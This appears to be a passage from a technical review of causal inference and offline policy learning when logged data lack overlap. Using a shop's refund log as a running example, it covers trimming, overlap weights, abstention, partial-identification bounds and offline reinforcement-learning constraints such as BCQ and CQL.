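Capping, also called truncation or clipping, keeps every case but limits its weight. *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011) uses "trimming" for what most of the other papers here call truncation. A common version treats any propensity below 10% as 10%. Each mid-sized approval then stands for 10 requests instead of 12.5, so the 20 approvals stand for 200 requests instead of 250. This makes the estimate steadier but biased, because mid-sized requests now count for less than their share. Capping doesn't help with the large requests, because there are no approvals to weight.

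Overlap weighting gives each case a weight of e(1 − e), where e is its propensity. The weight is highest at a propensity of 0.5 and falls smoothly to zero at 0 and 1. Crump and colleagues proved that, if outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, no other way of weighting the groups gives a more precise estimate. Liu and colleagues add that the analyst doesn't have to choose a cut-off. In the refund log, a small request gets a weight of 0.25, a mid-sized one 0.0736 and a large one zero, so the 250 mid-sized requests together count as much as about 74 small ones.

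To see how the choice affects the answer, suppose an approval raises a customer's later spending by £20 for small requests and £100 for mid-sized ones.

| Method | Small requests' share | Mid-sized requests' share | Variance, relative to the first row | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop only the large requests | 74% | 26% | 1.00 | £41 |
| Cap propensities at 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.89 | £38 |
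| Keep propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0.83 | £20 |
| Overlap weights | 90% | 10% | 0.75 | £28 |

The capping row uses Liu and colleagues' formula, in which a case with a propensity e below the cut-off α counts as e/α of a case.

### A different population

The estimates range from £20 to £41 even though every method uses the same effect for small requests and the same effect for mid-sized ones. They differ because each applies to a different mix of customers, and none applies to the shop's actual mix of 70% small, 25% mid-sized and 5% large. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) gives this as a disadvantage of trimming, since the people who remain may not represent the population the researchers set out to study.

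Crump and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to argue that the retained group is interesting in itself, and they recommend reporting its estimate alongside the one for the whole population. In the job-training data, the estimates for different groups had different signs, though all were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

Sometimes the narrower population is the right one. Yang and Ding (2017), in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, give the example of a chemotherapy that doctors never use for stage I breast cancer. Researchers can limit the study to stages II to IV, and readers will know whom the result covers. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, go further and argue that an average over everybody can be meaningless. An estimate of the benefits of breastfeeding, for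 example, should exclude babies whose mothers cannot breastfeed.

That argument is weaker when somebody is about to deploy a policy. Doctors still won't give the chemotherapy to stage I patients, but the shop's new rule would approve half of the large refunds. Trimming removes the customers whom the new rule would treat most differently, so the estimate leaves out most of what the shop is changing.

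Capping is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues describe it as keeping the original population but introducing some bias, while *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* warns that it may also change the population. The arithmetic is the same either way. The analyst presents the capped estimate as applying to the whole population, but it gives too little weight to people who received a treatment that is rare for their group.

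### How the methods perform under weak overlap

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 people each, and calculated the true values from a simulated population of 10 million. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 950 of the 1,000 datasets. Under poor overlap, with a correct propensity model, trimming, capping and overlap weights all met this standard for their own target populations, but ordinary weighting, which targets the whole population, did not. Overlap weights also gave steadier estimates than trimming.

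The researchers then left out the squares and products of variables that partly determined the propensities. Most of the intervals now missed the true value too often, and combining flexible machine-learning models did not fully correct this. A better weighting method therefore still needs a good propensity model.

*Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020), which also used 1,000 simulated datasets, shows how much the target populations of different methods can differ. The methods' true effects ranged from 1.52 to 1.56 with good overlap and from 1.17 to 1.47 with poor overlap, so the choice of method mattered much more when overlap was poor. Trimming at 0.1 and overlap weights had similar true effects in most scenarios. Ordinary weighting produced intervals that usually contained the true value even when the estimate was badly biased, but only because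 the intervals were so wide.

A hard cut-off has a further weakness. A case with an estimated propensity of 0.101 stays in and one with 0.099 goes out, so a small error in the propensity model changes who is in the study. Matsouaka and Zhou point out that arbitrary thresholds also leave room for cherry-picking. Yang and Ding replace the step with a steep slope. Their weight for each case is

Φ((e − 0.1) / ε) × Φ((0.9 − e) / ε),

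where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and ε sets the steepness. A case exactly at a cut-off gets a weight of one half, and as ε shrinks, the slope approaches the hard cut-off. The smooth version lets the analyst calculate an uncertainty that includes the uncertainty about who belongs in the retained population.

Yang and Ding tested this on simulated samples of 500. In a scenario with strongly separated groups and a correct propensity model, estimates from the hard and smooth cut-offs both averaged 1.33, which was the true effect. Smoothing with ε at 0.0001 cut the variance from 0.0471 to 0.0445. In another scenario, the propensity and outcome models were both wrong. The true effect was 5.96, but estimates averaged 8.93 with the hard cut-off and 8.94 with the smooth one. Smoothing slightly reduced the variance in the first scenario but did not reduce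 the bias in the second.

### From trimming to abstaining

Trimming lets an analyst leave a request out of an average, but the shop still has to answer that customer. The natural way to apply trimming to a policy is to have it act only inside the retained region and otherwise abstain, by passing the case to a person or taking a default action. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) explicitly takes this approach, giving no recommendation to anyone whose case is trimmed.

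Suppose the new rule decides small requests and defers the rest to the staff whose decisions produced the log. The combined policy satisfies positivity because it takes no action that the staff never took. Every importance weight is 1, because the new rule approves half of the small requests, exactly as the staff do. The log can therefore be used to evaluate the combined policy for all customers, provided that staff treat the requests they receive as they did before. This assumption may fail if they get busier or read a deferral as a sign of fraud. The shop also gives up a lot by deferring, because after trimming at 0.1 the new rule would not change the approval rate for any size of request.

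The derivation of the 0.1 cut-off accounts for the noise in an average but not the harm from a wrong decision, so it doesn't make the cut-off a safety threshold. The rule also depends on the proportion of approvals rather than their number. If the log were a hundred times larger, it would contain 2,000 mid-sized approvals, enough to estimate how those refunds turn out, but the rule would still drop them all. In a log with only ten small requests, five of them approved, it would keep all ten.

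Jesson and colleagues built a dataset around this problem from images of handwritten digits, some of which receive a "treatment". Half of the images are nines, which get the treatment one time in nine. Twos always get it, and every other digit gets it half of the time. Nines have a low propensity, but they are so common that the data contain twice as many treated nines as treated examples of any other digit except two. A plausible pair of propensity cut-offs rejects the twos, as it should, but also starts to reject nines, for which the estimates are most reliable. Deferring based on such cut-offs can be worse than deferring at random.

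Their alternative is to defer when the model is uncertain about the effect. They run a neural network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much its predictions disagree. In one test, based on a real programme for infants with simulated outcomes, they removed unmarried mothers from the training data and then had each method reject half of the test cases. Across six kinds of model, the average error in the estimated effects was 2.2 to 2.6 with random rejection, 2.0 to 2.7 with propensity trimming and 1.2 to 1.8 with the uncertainty rule. Trimming did worse than the uncertainty rule partly because a propensity doesn't measure whether the data contain similar people. The tests involve single decisions on artificial or partly artificial data, so they are evidence against translating trimming directly but don't show that the uncertainty rule is safe in use.

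### Pricing an abstention

Jesson and colleagues scored a wrong recommendation as 1 and a deferral as 0, and noted that a real threshold should depend on the costs of different errors. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 rule of abstaining when the risk of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose a supervisor's check costs £8 and always catches fraud. Whatever the propensity, checking an £800 refund instead of approving it is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 1%, while for a £50 refund the chance has to be above 16%.

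But the calculation needs the probability of fraud, which the shop can't estimate from the log for large refunds. For those, it has to defer or use evidence from elsewhere.

The same limit applies to the method that Sawarni and colleagues propose. It uses half of the data to find the best-looking policy and others that do almost as well. It then considers abstaining on the cases where these policies disagree, and uses the other half of the data to choose the final version. Each abstention earns the average outcome of the two actions plus a small bonus p. The researchers prove that, with n cases and known propensities that never fall below κ or rise above 1 − κ, the shortfall against the best policy in the permitted class shrinks roughly in proportion to

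1 / (pnκ²).

If κ falls from 10% to 1%, the guarantee becomes 100 times weaker, and at zero it disappears. The method is designed for cases where the data leave it unclear which action is better, and its guarantee doesn't cover actions that nobody has tried.

They also tested a version that replaces each abstention with the existing policy's decision and adopts the combined policy only if it passes a statistical test on separate data. On synthetic data with at least 1,000 cases, this version improved on the existing policy more often and by a larger margin than the alternatives, and it kept wrongful adoptions to 5% or less. With 500 cases or fewer, a simpler method did better.

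### Who bears the cost

Abstaining can help or harm the people it singles out, depending on how their cases are then handled. A customer with an £800 claim may benefit if a supervisor reads it carefully. If the claim goes back to staff who have always refused such claims, an honest customer loses £800, and the shop's error rate for automated decisions still looks excellent. Similarly, if a lender's officers have never approved anyone from a certain district, a policy that defers to them would preserve those refusals and any prejudice behind them.

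Which groups lose out depends on the abstention rule. Matsouaka and Zhou note that clinical trials often include too few older patients, women and members of ethnic minorities. A propensity cut-off would keep these patients, because a trial randomises everyone it enrols. A rule based on uncertainty would probably defer more often for them, because the training data contain fewer similar cases.

Deferring to staff can also make a gap in the data permanent. If staff continue to refuse every large request, next year's log will contain more refusals and still no approvals. The shop can watch for this by recording how often the policy defers, how long customers wait and what they finally receive for each size of request. Approving a random 10% of large requests would cost money, but it would add about five approvals to the log for every 50 large requests.

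## Bounding what could happen outside the data

The log has no results for 25 of every 1,000 decisions that the new rule would make, but the shop can calculate the best and worst effect those decisions could have on the overall result without trimming the large requests or handing them back to staff. Statisticians call this partial identification because it gives a range instead of a single number. An analyst can narrow the range by making assumptions about outcomes outside the data, and the methods differ mainly in the assumptions they use.

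### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the shop scores each decision 1 if the customer buys again within a year and 0 if not. The average outcome under the rule is then the share of customers who would return. Splitting that average by whether staff ever made the decision, as Khan and colleagues do, gives the following, with invented return rates:

| Decision under the new rule | Share of decisions | Customers who return | Contribution to the average |
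| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small request, approved | 35% | 80% | 0.2800 |
| Small request, refused | 35% | 50% | 0.1750 |
| Mid-sized request, approved | 12.5% | 60% | 0.0750 |
| Mid-sized request, refused | 12.5% | 40% | 0.0500 |
| Large request, refused | 2.5% | 30% | 0.0075 |
| Large request, approved | 2.5% | unknown | 0 to 0.0250 |

The first five rows add up to 0.5875, which would be the rule's average if none of the customers with large approved refunds returned. If all of them returned, the average would be 0.6125. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the width of this range equals the share of the policy's decisions that the data don't cover, which is 0.025 here.

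The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) explain in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* that Manski's bounds on a treatment's effect don't require overlap or measuring every confounder. But these bounds always include zero, so they can never show that a treatment works. Susmann and colleagues assume that the analyst has measured every confounder, so their bounds can exclude zero if the uncovered group is small compared with the effect in everybody else.

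The bounds also let the analyst treat rare actions as uncovered. With a threshold of 10%, the mid-sized approvals would join the large ones, and the range for the refund rule would widen from 0.025 to 0.15. But the estimate would no longer depend on 20 approvals, which contribute a sampling error of about 0.027 in either direction. Removing that error doesn't justify the wider range for this log, but it could if a few cases carried very large weights. An analyst who tries many thresholds and reports the narrowest interval has to widen it to account for that choice. In Susmann and colleagues' experience, trying 162 combinations of settings raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from the usual 1.96 to about 2.1.

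### A tight average and an unknown action

A tight bound on a policy's average doesn't show that its individual actions are safe. The range for the rule's average is narrow only because the rule approves few large refunds. For any one £800 refund, the chance that the customer returns could still be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a policy took an untried action once in a million decisions, its average would be known to within 0.000001, even if that action always turned out badly.

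If the shop refused every large request instead, and 30% of those customers returned as before, the average would be 0.595. That lies inside the range of 0.5875 to 0.6125 for approving them, so the bounds don't show whether approving or refusing large requests would give the better average.

Worst-case bounds also need an outcome with known limits, which return rates have but losses may not. If a refund can be as large as £5,000, the 25 uncovered approvals per 1,000 requests could cost the shop anything from nothing to £125,000.

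### What ordinary weighting puts in the gap

An analyst who applied importance weights to the log without accounting for the uncovered decisions would get 0.5875, the bottom of the range, because weighting implicitly gives each of those decisions an outcome of zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the resulting error equals the missing outcomes' contribution to the average. They also prove that the expected average weight and the uncovered share of decisions sum to 1, as they do in the refund log.

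Counting untried actions as zero is cautious only if zero is a low score. If outcomes run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible result, and weighting will favour policies that take untried actions. In Sachdeva and colleagues' example, a good policy has a true average of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the data don't cover 60% of the bad policy's decisions, and those decisions would all score −1, weighting leaves their −0.6 out of its average and the two policies tie at −0.1, however much more data is collected from the same source.

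The paper compares several remedies on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset. The researchers turned both into artificial logs and removed every action with a propensity below 1%. Banning uncovered actions worked poorly, perhaps because the ban often removed the best action. Assuming the worst possible outcome for uncovered actions usually did better. Using a model to predict their outcomes did better still, but performance fell substantially when the researchers removed some of the model's input variables. They recommend limiting the share of a policy's decisions that are uncovered, using the average weight to estimate that share. This approach performed well on both datasets and doesn't need an outcome model.

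### Assuming that outcomes change gradually

Worst-case bounds treat a £501 refund as if the shop knew nothing about it, although it has results for £499 refunds. Khan and colleagues use this nearby evidence by limiting how fast the average outcome of an action can change between situations. For an average outcome m, situations x and x′, and a distance d between them, they assume

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

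Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and L is the highest rate of change it allows. The condition applies to averages, so two almost identical customers can still behave differently.

Suppose 60% of customers return after an approved £500 refund, and the analyst assumes that this rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per £100. The return rate then lies between 40% and 80% at £700, and between 20% and 100% at £900. From £1,100 upwards, the smoothness assumption no longer helps because the range is 0% to 100%.

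When there are many covered situations, each one gives its own limits, and all of them must hold. The lower bound at an uncovered situation x is therefore the best that any covered situation offers:

lower bound = the largest value of m(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ) over covered situations xⱼ.

The upper bound is the smallest value of m(xⱼ) + L × d(x, xⱼ). Averaging these limits over the policy's uncovered decisions and adding the part the data determine gives bounds on the policy's overall average. If all the large approvals were for £700, the rule's average would lie between 0.5975 and 0.6075. The shop could also conclude that approving those requests brings back more customers than refusing them, because 0.4 is greater than 0.3.

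Uncovered situations never tighten each other's bounds. The lower bound at £700 is 0.4, and extending it to £900 subtracts another 0.2. That leaves 0.2, the same bound as extending directly from £500. With several variables, a detour through an uncovered situation can't be shorter than the direct route, so it can't give a tighter bound. Khan and colleagues prove that the formula therefore exactly solves what would otherwise be a large optimisation problem. Another thousand refusals of large requests wouldn't narrow the range for approving any of them. That would take more approvals, and those closest to the gap would usually help most.

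The closest covered case doesn't always give the best limit, though. Suppose the shop also records how long people have been customers, and counts one year as the same distance as £100. For a £700 request from a two-year customer, the nearest covered case is a £500 request from another two-year customer, with an average of 0.6 and a lower limit of 0.4. If £500 requests from three-year customers average 0.68, they give a tighter lower limit of 0.46, even though they are slightly further away (2.24 units instead of 2).

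Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, use one comparison point and accept the wider range that results. They study policies that adjust an amount, such as cutting everybody's exposure to pesticides by 20%. The nearest comparison points all lie on the edge of the covered region, where the data contain almost no cases, so the researchers move the points slightly inwards. This lets them calculate confidence intervals for the bounds, which Khan and colleagues leave to future work. In Koo and colleagues' analysis of pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers, some reductions in exposure appeared protective under standard methods. Those findings no longer held once the researchers allowed modest changes in the outcome beyond the covered region.

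### Tests on yeast and news data

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on a public dataset of yeast samples, each with eight measurements between 0 and 1 and a class label. They kept the four most common classes, which left 1,299 samples, and treated the guessed class as the action. The score was 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The target policy guessed according to the probabilities from a logistic regression. The logging policy used the same regression but set every probability below 0.05 to zero, so it never made some guesses that the target policy sometimes made.

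The researchers drew 10,000 artificial logs of each size and checked how often the bounds contained the target policy's true average, allowing a margin of 0.01 at either end.

| Permitted change (L) | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 79% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 68% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
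| 5 | 71% | 87% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit (worst-case bounds) | 75% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

The failures at L = 1 and L = 2 have a different cause from the rest. If the outcome model fitted to the covered cases changes faster than L allows, no curve can satisfy the assumption and the bounds don't exist. Khan and colleagues counted such logs as misses. The conflict with the assumption often appeared only in larger logs. With L = 1, bounds existed for 79% of logs with 1,000 cases but only 0.2% of those with 2,000. With L = 2, they existed for nearly every log of up to 5,000 cases but only 11% of those with 10,000.

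With 1,000 cases, even the worst-case bounds missed the true value a quarter of the time, although their assumption is true by construction. The ends of the range are estimates, and the test allowed for sampling error only through the 0.01 margin. With a margin of 0.005, the worst-case bounds contained the true value in 59% of the smallest logs and 90% of the largest. L = 5 is also a weak assumption here, because it allows the average to go from 0 to 1 when a single measurement changes by 0.2.

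Khan and colleagues also compared the width of their bounds with that of a 2021 method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for learning safe policies. They reduced each measurement to whether it was below 0.5 and set L to 1, which can't be too small here because any two different situations are at least 1 apart. The earlier method's intervals were 43% to 58% wider across six sample sizes. With 1,000 cases, their average width was 0.0049, compared with 0.0031 for Khan and colleagues' method. Some of the extra width arises because the earlier method uses a cautious lower limit for the whole fitted curve instead of the curve itself. That caution is useful for choosing a policy, but it makes the intervals needlessly wide for estimating a policy's value.

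A second experiment used visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured articles at random. The researchers kept only the visits that fitted a more selective policy, which never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated less selective policies that would show those articles to some of these users. The original random data let them independently estimate how well those policies would perform.

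Between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases were uncovered, depending on the target policy. A fitted model overestimated the click rate, and its error grew with the uncovered share. The smoothness bounds also widened as the uncovered share grew. With L = 1, they were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds. For the larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the 95% interval from the random data. Overlap is weaker evidence than bounds that contain a known true value, but the Yahoo test used real clicks instead of outcomes constructed from class labels.

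### Choosing L and the distance

The data can show that a value of L is too low. If 75% of customers return after a £400 refund and 60% after a £500 refund, a limit of 0.1 per £100 is too strict. Khan and colleagues suggest setting L no lower than the steepest change in the fitted model within the covered region. This minimum depends on the model. A smooth model is a better choice than a decision tree, which predicts in steps and can give very different predictions for two almost identical requests.

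No amount of data from the same source can show that L is large enough outside the covered region. Fraudsters might ignore refunds below £500 and target everything above it. The return rate could then drop suddenly at £500, and the log would look the same as it would without the drop. Such a drop may even be most likely where the data stop, because, as Sachdeva and colleagues point out, logging policies tend to rule out actions with poor results.

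With Koo and colleagues' bounds, the analyst has to defend the limit only between each uncovered situation and its comparison point, not between every pair of situations. The shop would therefore have to ask whether return rates could fall by more than 0.2 between £500 and £700, which a manager with experience of refund fraud might be able to answer.

Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value of L. The analyst can instead decide what a policy has to achieve and work out how large L could be before the bounds stop guaranteeing it. Readers who think L could exceed that limit can then see exactly which assumption they dispute. If the shop wants large approvals to bring back more than 30% of customers at £700, the bounds guarantee this as long as the return rate changes by less than 0.15 per £100. In the Yahoo data, one of the less selective policies would have a click rate of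 at least 4.5% if L were no more than 0.5.

Choosing the distance takes as much thought as choosing L. Someone has to decide whether a year as a customer counts as much as £100 or £1,000, and the bounds depend on that decision. With many variables, most situations are far apart, so the bounds become loose. Categories such as shoes and jewellery have no natural distance between them, so Koo and colleagues compare cases only within the same category, which requires covered cases in every category.

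More variables also make the bounds harder to estimate. Khan and colleagues show that, in the hardest problems, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of cases and d the number of variables. Halving the error would then take eight times as much data with one variable and 1,024 times as much with eight.

### Gaussian processes

Some analysts prefer a probability distribution to a hard limit. The method in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* starts from a distribution over possible curves for the treatment effect, in which people with similar characteristics have similar effects. The data then make some curves more plausible than others. For a simple case with one treated and one untreated person, at x₁ and x₂, the variance of the untreated person's estimated effect is

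η² × [1 − η² / (η² + σ²) × exp(−(x₁ − x₂)² / l²)].

Here η² is the variance the analyst gave the effect before seeing any data, σ² is the noise variance in the outcomes, and l is the distance over which effects stay similar. If η² and σ² are both 1, the variance is 0.5 when the two people are identical, 0.82 when they are one l apart, and 0.99 when they are two l apart.

The estimate becomes less certain with distance from the data, as it should, but only up to the variance the analyst started with. Far from the data, the model returns to its starting assumption of an average effect of zero. The analyst has to trust a prior distribution and a value of l learned from the covered region, instead of a maximum slope. The method is meant for practical violations, not structural ones.

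In simulations with three variables and a simple linear outcome, about 95% of the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect, even with substantial gaps in overlap. With ten confounders and a more complicated outcome, only 43% did. The share was 7% when the researchers added 25 irrelevant variables and 35% when they added 50. For a rival extrapolation method, the share was about half in all three ten-confounder cases. Intervals that widen where data are sparse can therefore still be too narrow.

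### Using earlier information

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) avoids the gap by calculating the weights from earlier data. Customers whose accounts looked the same last month may make requests of any size this month. If last month's account doesn't help predict the size of this month's request, every approval gets a weight of 1.35, just as it did when the analyst left request size out of the propensity model.

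Used alone, those weights hid the gap, but Tamano's method also fits a model of outcomes that does use the current request, and applies the weights only to that model's errors. The result is unbiased under three conditions. Staff decisions must depend only on the current request. Staff must have already made every decision the new policy might make for some customers with the same earlier account. And once the earlier account and the decision are fixed, the model's errors must not depend on the current request.

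Tamano calls this last condition residual invariance. If the model overestimates return rates by five percentage points after small approvals, it must also overestimate them by five points after large approvals to the same kind of customer. This is weaker than assuming the model is correct, but the shop can't check it without approving some large refunds.

On synthetic data, the method's error stayed near zero as the uncovered share rose, except at the highest shares, while the standard methods' error grew sharply. Tamano had designed these data so that the earlier information always provided overlap, and the main tests left out the interaction between current and earlier information that would break residual invariance. A test on 16,043 intensive-care stays is not decisive either. The four methods estimated how often patients' blood pressure would be adequate an hour after a decision about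 drugs to raise it, and all gave values between 0.953 and 0.954. The true value is unknown, and the effective sample size of 13,676 suggests that overlap was already good.

### Bound width as an alarm

The width of the smoothness bounds could also be used to flag individual decisions. This is an inference from how the bounds work, and none of these studies tested it. For refund approvals, the width is 0.4 at £700, 0.8 at £900 and 1 from £1,100 upwards. A shop that tolerated a width of up to 0.4 would let the rule approve refunds of up to £700 and send larger ones to a supervisor. The propensity is zero for all of these requests, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

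The Yahoo experiment offers some indirect support, because the bounds widened as the model's predictions got worse. But it compared a few policies on one hour of data, and an alarm has to work for single decisions.

The shop might do better to use the lower bound, because a wide range is harmless if even its worst value is acceptable. If 30% of customers return after being refused a large request, approving is at least as good as refusing for requests up to £800, where the lower bound reaches 0.3. Offline reinforcement learning uses a related idea, pessimistic value estimates, during training.

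Either alarm can fail to go off. If return rates collapse just above £500, a limit of 0.1 per £100 will make a £600 refund look safer than it is. The width is zero wherever staff have a positive chance of approving a request, even if the log contains only one such approval, so the shop needs a separate allowance for sampling error. An action that has failed hundreds of times in the log also has a width of zero, so a shop that relied on width alone would let the rule keep taking it.

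## Keeping a policy inside its data during training

So far the shop has written its refund rule first and looked for gaps afterwards. It could instead train a policy on the log and keep it out of the gaps during training. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do this for sequences of decisions, and to do better than the people or programs that produced the data. Without precautions, though, training tends to favour untried actions, because their results can be greatly overestimated and the log has no data to correct the estimates.

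### How errors start and spread

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value Q(x, a) for each action a in each situation x. This is the total reward to expect from taking the action and choosing well afterwards. Training goes through the logged decisions and repeatedly updates their values:

Q(x, a) ← r + γ × max Q(x′, a′), taken over all actions a′.

Here r is the reward that followed the decision, x′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

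The maximum includes actions that nobody has tried in x′. A neural network still estimates values for them, and *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The estimates can be too high or too low, but the maximum tends to select those that are too high. If three untried actions are all worth £0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be £10 too high or £10 too low, the highest estimate will be £10 seven times out of eight.

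Suppose the shop's staff can approve a claim or refuse it, and customers always complain about a refusal. Staff answer complaints with a voucher or a phone call, and on the phone they either apologise or offer a discount. Staff have never paid a customer double the claim, which would cost the shop £200, but the model's initial estimate of the value of doing so is +£80. The other initial estimates are correct, and γ is 1.

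| Situation | Action | In the log? | True value | Starting estimate | After one update | After two updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Approve | Yes | £50 | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| Claim | Refuse | Yes | £30 | £30 | £30 | £80 |
| Complaint | Send a voucher | Yes | £30 | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Complaint | Phone the customer | Yes | £25 | £25 | £80 | £80 |
| Phone call | Apologise | Yes | £20 | £20 | £20 | £20 |
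| Phone call | Offer a discount | Yes | £25 | £25 | £25 | £25 |
| Phone call | Pay double | Never | −£200 | £80 | £80 | £80 |

The first update raises the value of phoning to £80, because paying double looks like the best thing to do on the phone. The second raises the value of refusing. The resulting policy refuses every claim, phones everybody who complains and pays them double, so it loses £200 per customer when it could have made £50. The values of refusing and phoning are now wrong too, even if the log contains thousands of examples of each.

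Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) derive a limit on this build-up in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. The error in a value after an update is at most the new error from that update plus γ times the largest error expected in the next situation. If every update adds an error of at most δ, the total can approach δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99. More data from the same source may not help. When they trained a standard algorithm on an expert's data for halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, its actual returns were negative while its estimated values were very large, and larger samples didn't close the gap.

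Fujimoto, Meger and Precup found the same problem with hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same million steps of data, but only one controlled the robot while the data came in. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, an agent trained on an expert's data soon learned to take actions the expert did not, and its value estimates grew without limit.

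### Four kinds of constraint

The usual remedy is to restrict which actions the learner can choose. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the existing restrictions into three kinds and add a fourth. To compare them, suppose 100 customers returned the same faulty kettle. Staff gave no refund to 90 of them, a half refund to eight and a full refund to two. Suppose also that full refunds are best for the shop.

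| Constraint | Rule | Effect on kettle claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density | The difference between π and β stays below a limit | With a limit of 0.1 on total variation distance, full refunds can rise from 2% to 12% at most |
| Support | Only actions with β(a \| x) above a threshold | With a threshold of 1%, the policy can refund every kettle in full |
| Logged actions only | Only actions that the log contains in situation x | The policy can pay nothing, half or everything, but not 60% |
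| Neighbourhood | Only actions within a set distance of an action logged in x | With a distance of 10 points, it can pay 0–10%, 40–60% or 90–100% |

A density constraint works well if the staff are already good at their jobs, but otherwise it forces the learned policy to repeat most of their mistakes. Mao and colleagues prove that when the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the logging policy is at most ε, the learned policy's return can't exceed the logging policy's by more than 2R√ε / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward for one step. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The KL penalties used in fine-tuning language models are also density constraints.

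A support constraint lets the policy take a good action every time, even if that action is rare in the training data. However, it requires estimating the logging policy's probabilities, which raises the same difficulties here as in checking overlap.

Using only logged actions avoids having to estimate the value of unlogged ones, but a robot rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice, so there may be only one logged action for each situation. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common method of this kind, therefore learns from similar situations. It fits a value to each situation and penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the value towards the best logged results. It can't discover good actions that are missing from the log.

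The neighbourhood constraint relies on similar actions having similar values, just as the Lipschitz bounds relied on similar situations having similar outcomes. Mao and colleagues prove that, with enough logged actions in a situation, their neighbourhoods closely approximate the support without a model of the logging policy. But if each action consists of six numbers, halving the distance takes at least 64 times as many logged actions, and most situations in such data have only one. The proof therefore gives little assurance for a typical robot dataset. A small change to an action can also change its value a lot. For example, a customer offered a 10% refund on a faulty kettle may be angrier than one who gets nothing.

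### From BCQ to conservative Q-learning

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a model to imitate the logged actions. The method draws several candidate actions from that model, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simplified it for problems with a fixed list of actions. An action stays available only if

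β(a | x) / (probability of the most likely action in x) > τ.

For a mid-sized refund, approval has a relative probability of 0.08 / 0.92, or about 0.087, so the policy can choose it when τ is 0.05 but not when τ is 0.1. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives imitation. In tests on Atari games, the existing methods learned from 10 million logged moves by a partly trained player but failed to outperform that player. The simplified BCQ matched or beat the player, even after the researchers removed the random moves the player had made to explore.

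Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ stays too close to the logging policy. If staff choose almost at random, a policy that has to resemble them will too, even if it is clear from the log which choices work. Their method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), tries to match only the logging policy's support. It does this approximately, by comparing samples of actions from the learned and logging policies.

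*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SPOT, a method that estimates the logging policy's probabilities directly. Ideally, every action the learned policy takes would have a log-probability under the logging policy above some threshold. Enforcing this in every situation is impractical, so SPOT requires it only on average, and a policy can meet the average while still taking unsupported actions. For example, if a policy's actions have a probability of 60% under the logging policy in half of its situations and 0.02% in the other half, the geometric mean is 1.1%, which passes a threshold of 1%. Anyone who receives a policy trained with a "support constraint" should therefore still check its support.

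Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates instead. It lowers the values of actions outside the data and raises those of logged actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the learned values are a lower bound on the policy's true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that, without approximation error, the gap between the learned and expected values is the chi-squared divergence between the learned policy and the one that produced the data. For the shop's new rule, that divergence is 0 for small requests and 2.4 for mid-sized ones. For large ones it is about 249 if staff approve one in a thousand. Mao and colleagues class CQL as a density constraint because it penalises a policy for often taking an action that is rare in the data, even when the logged results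 of that action are good. In the 2021 paper's tests, CQL did worse as the share of random data increased.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

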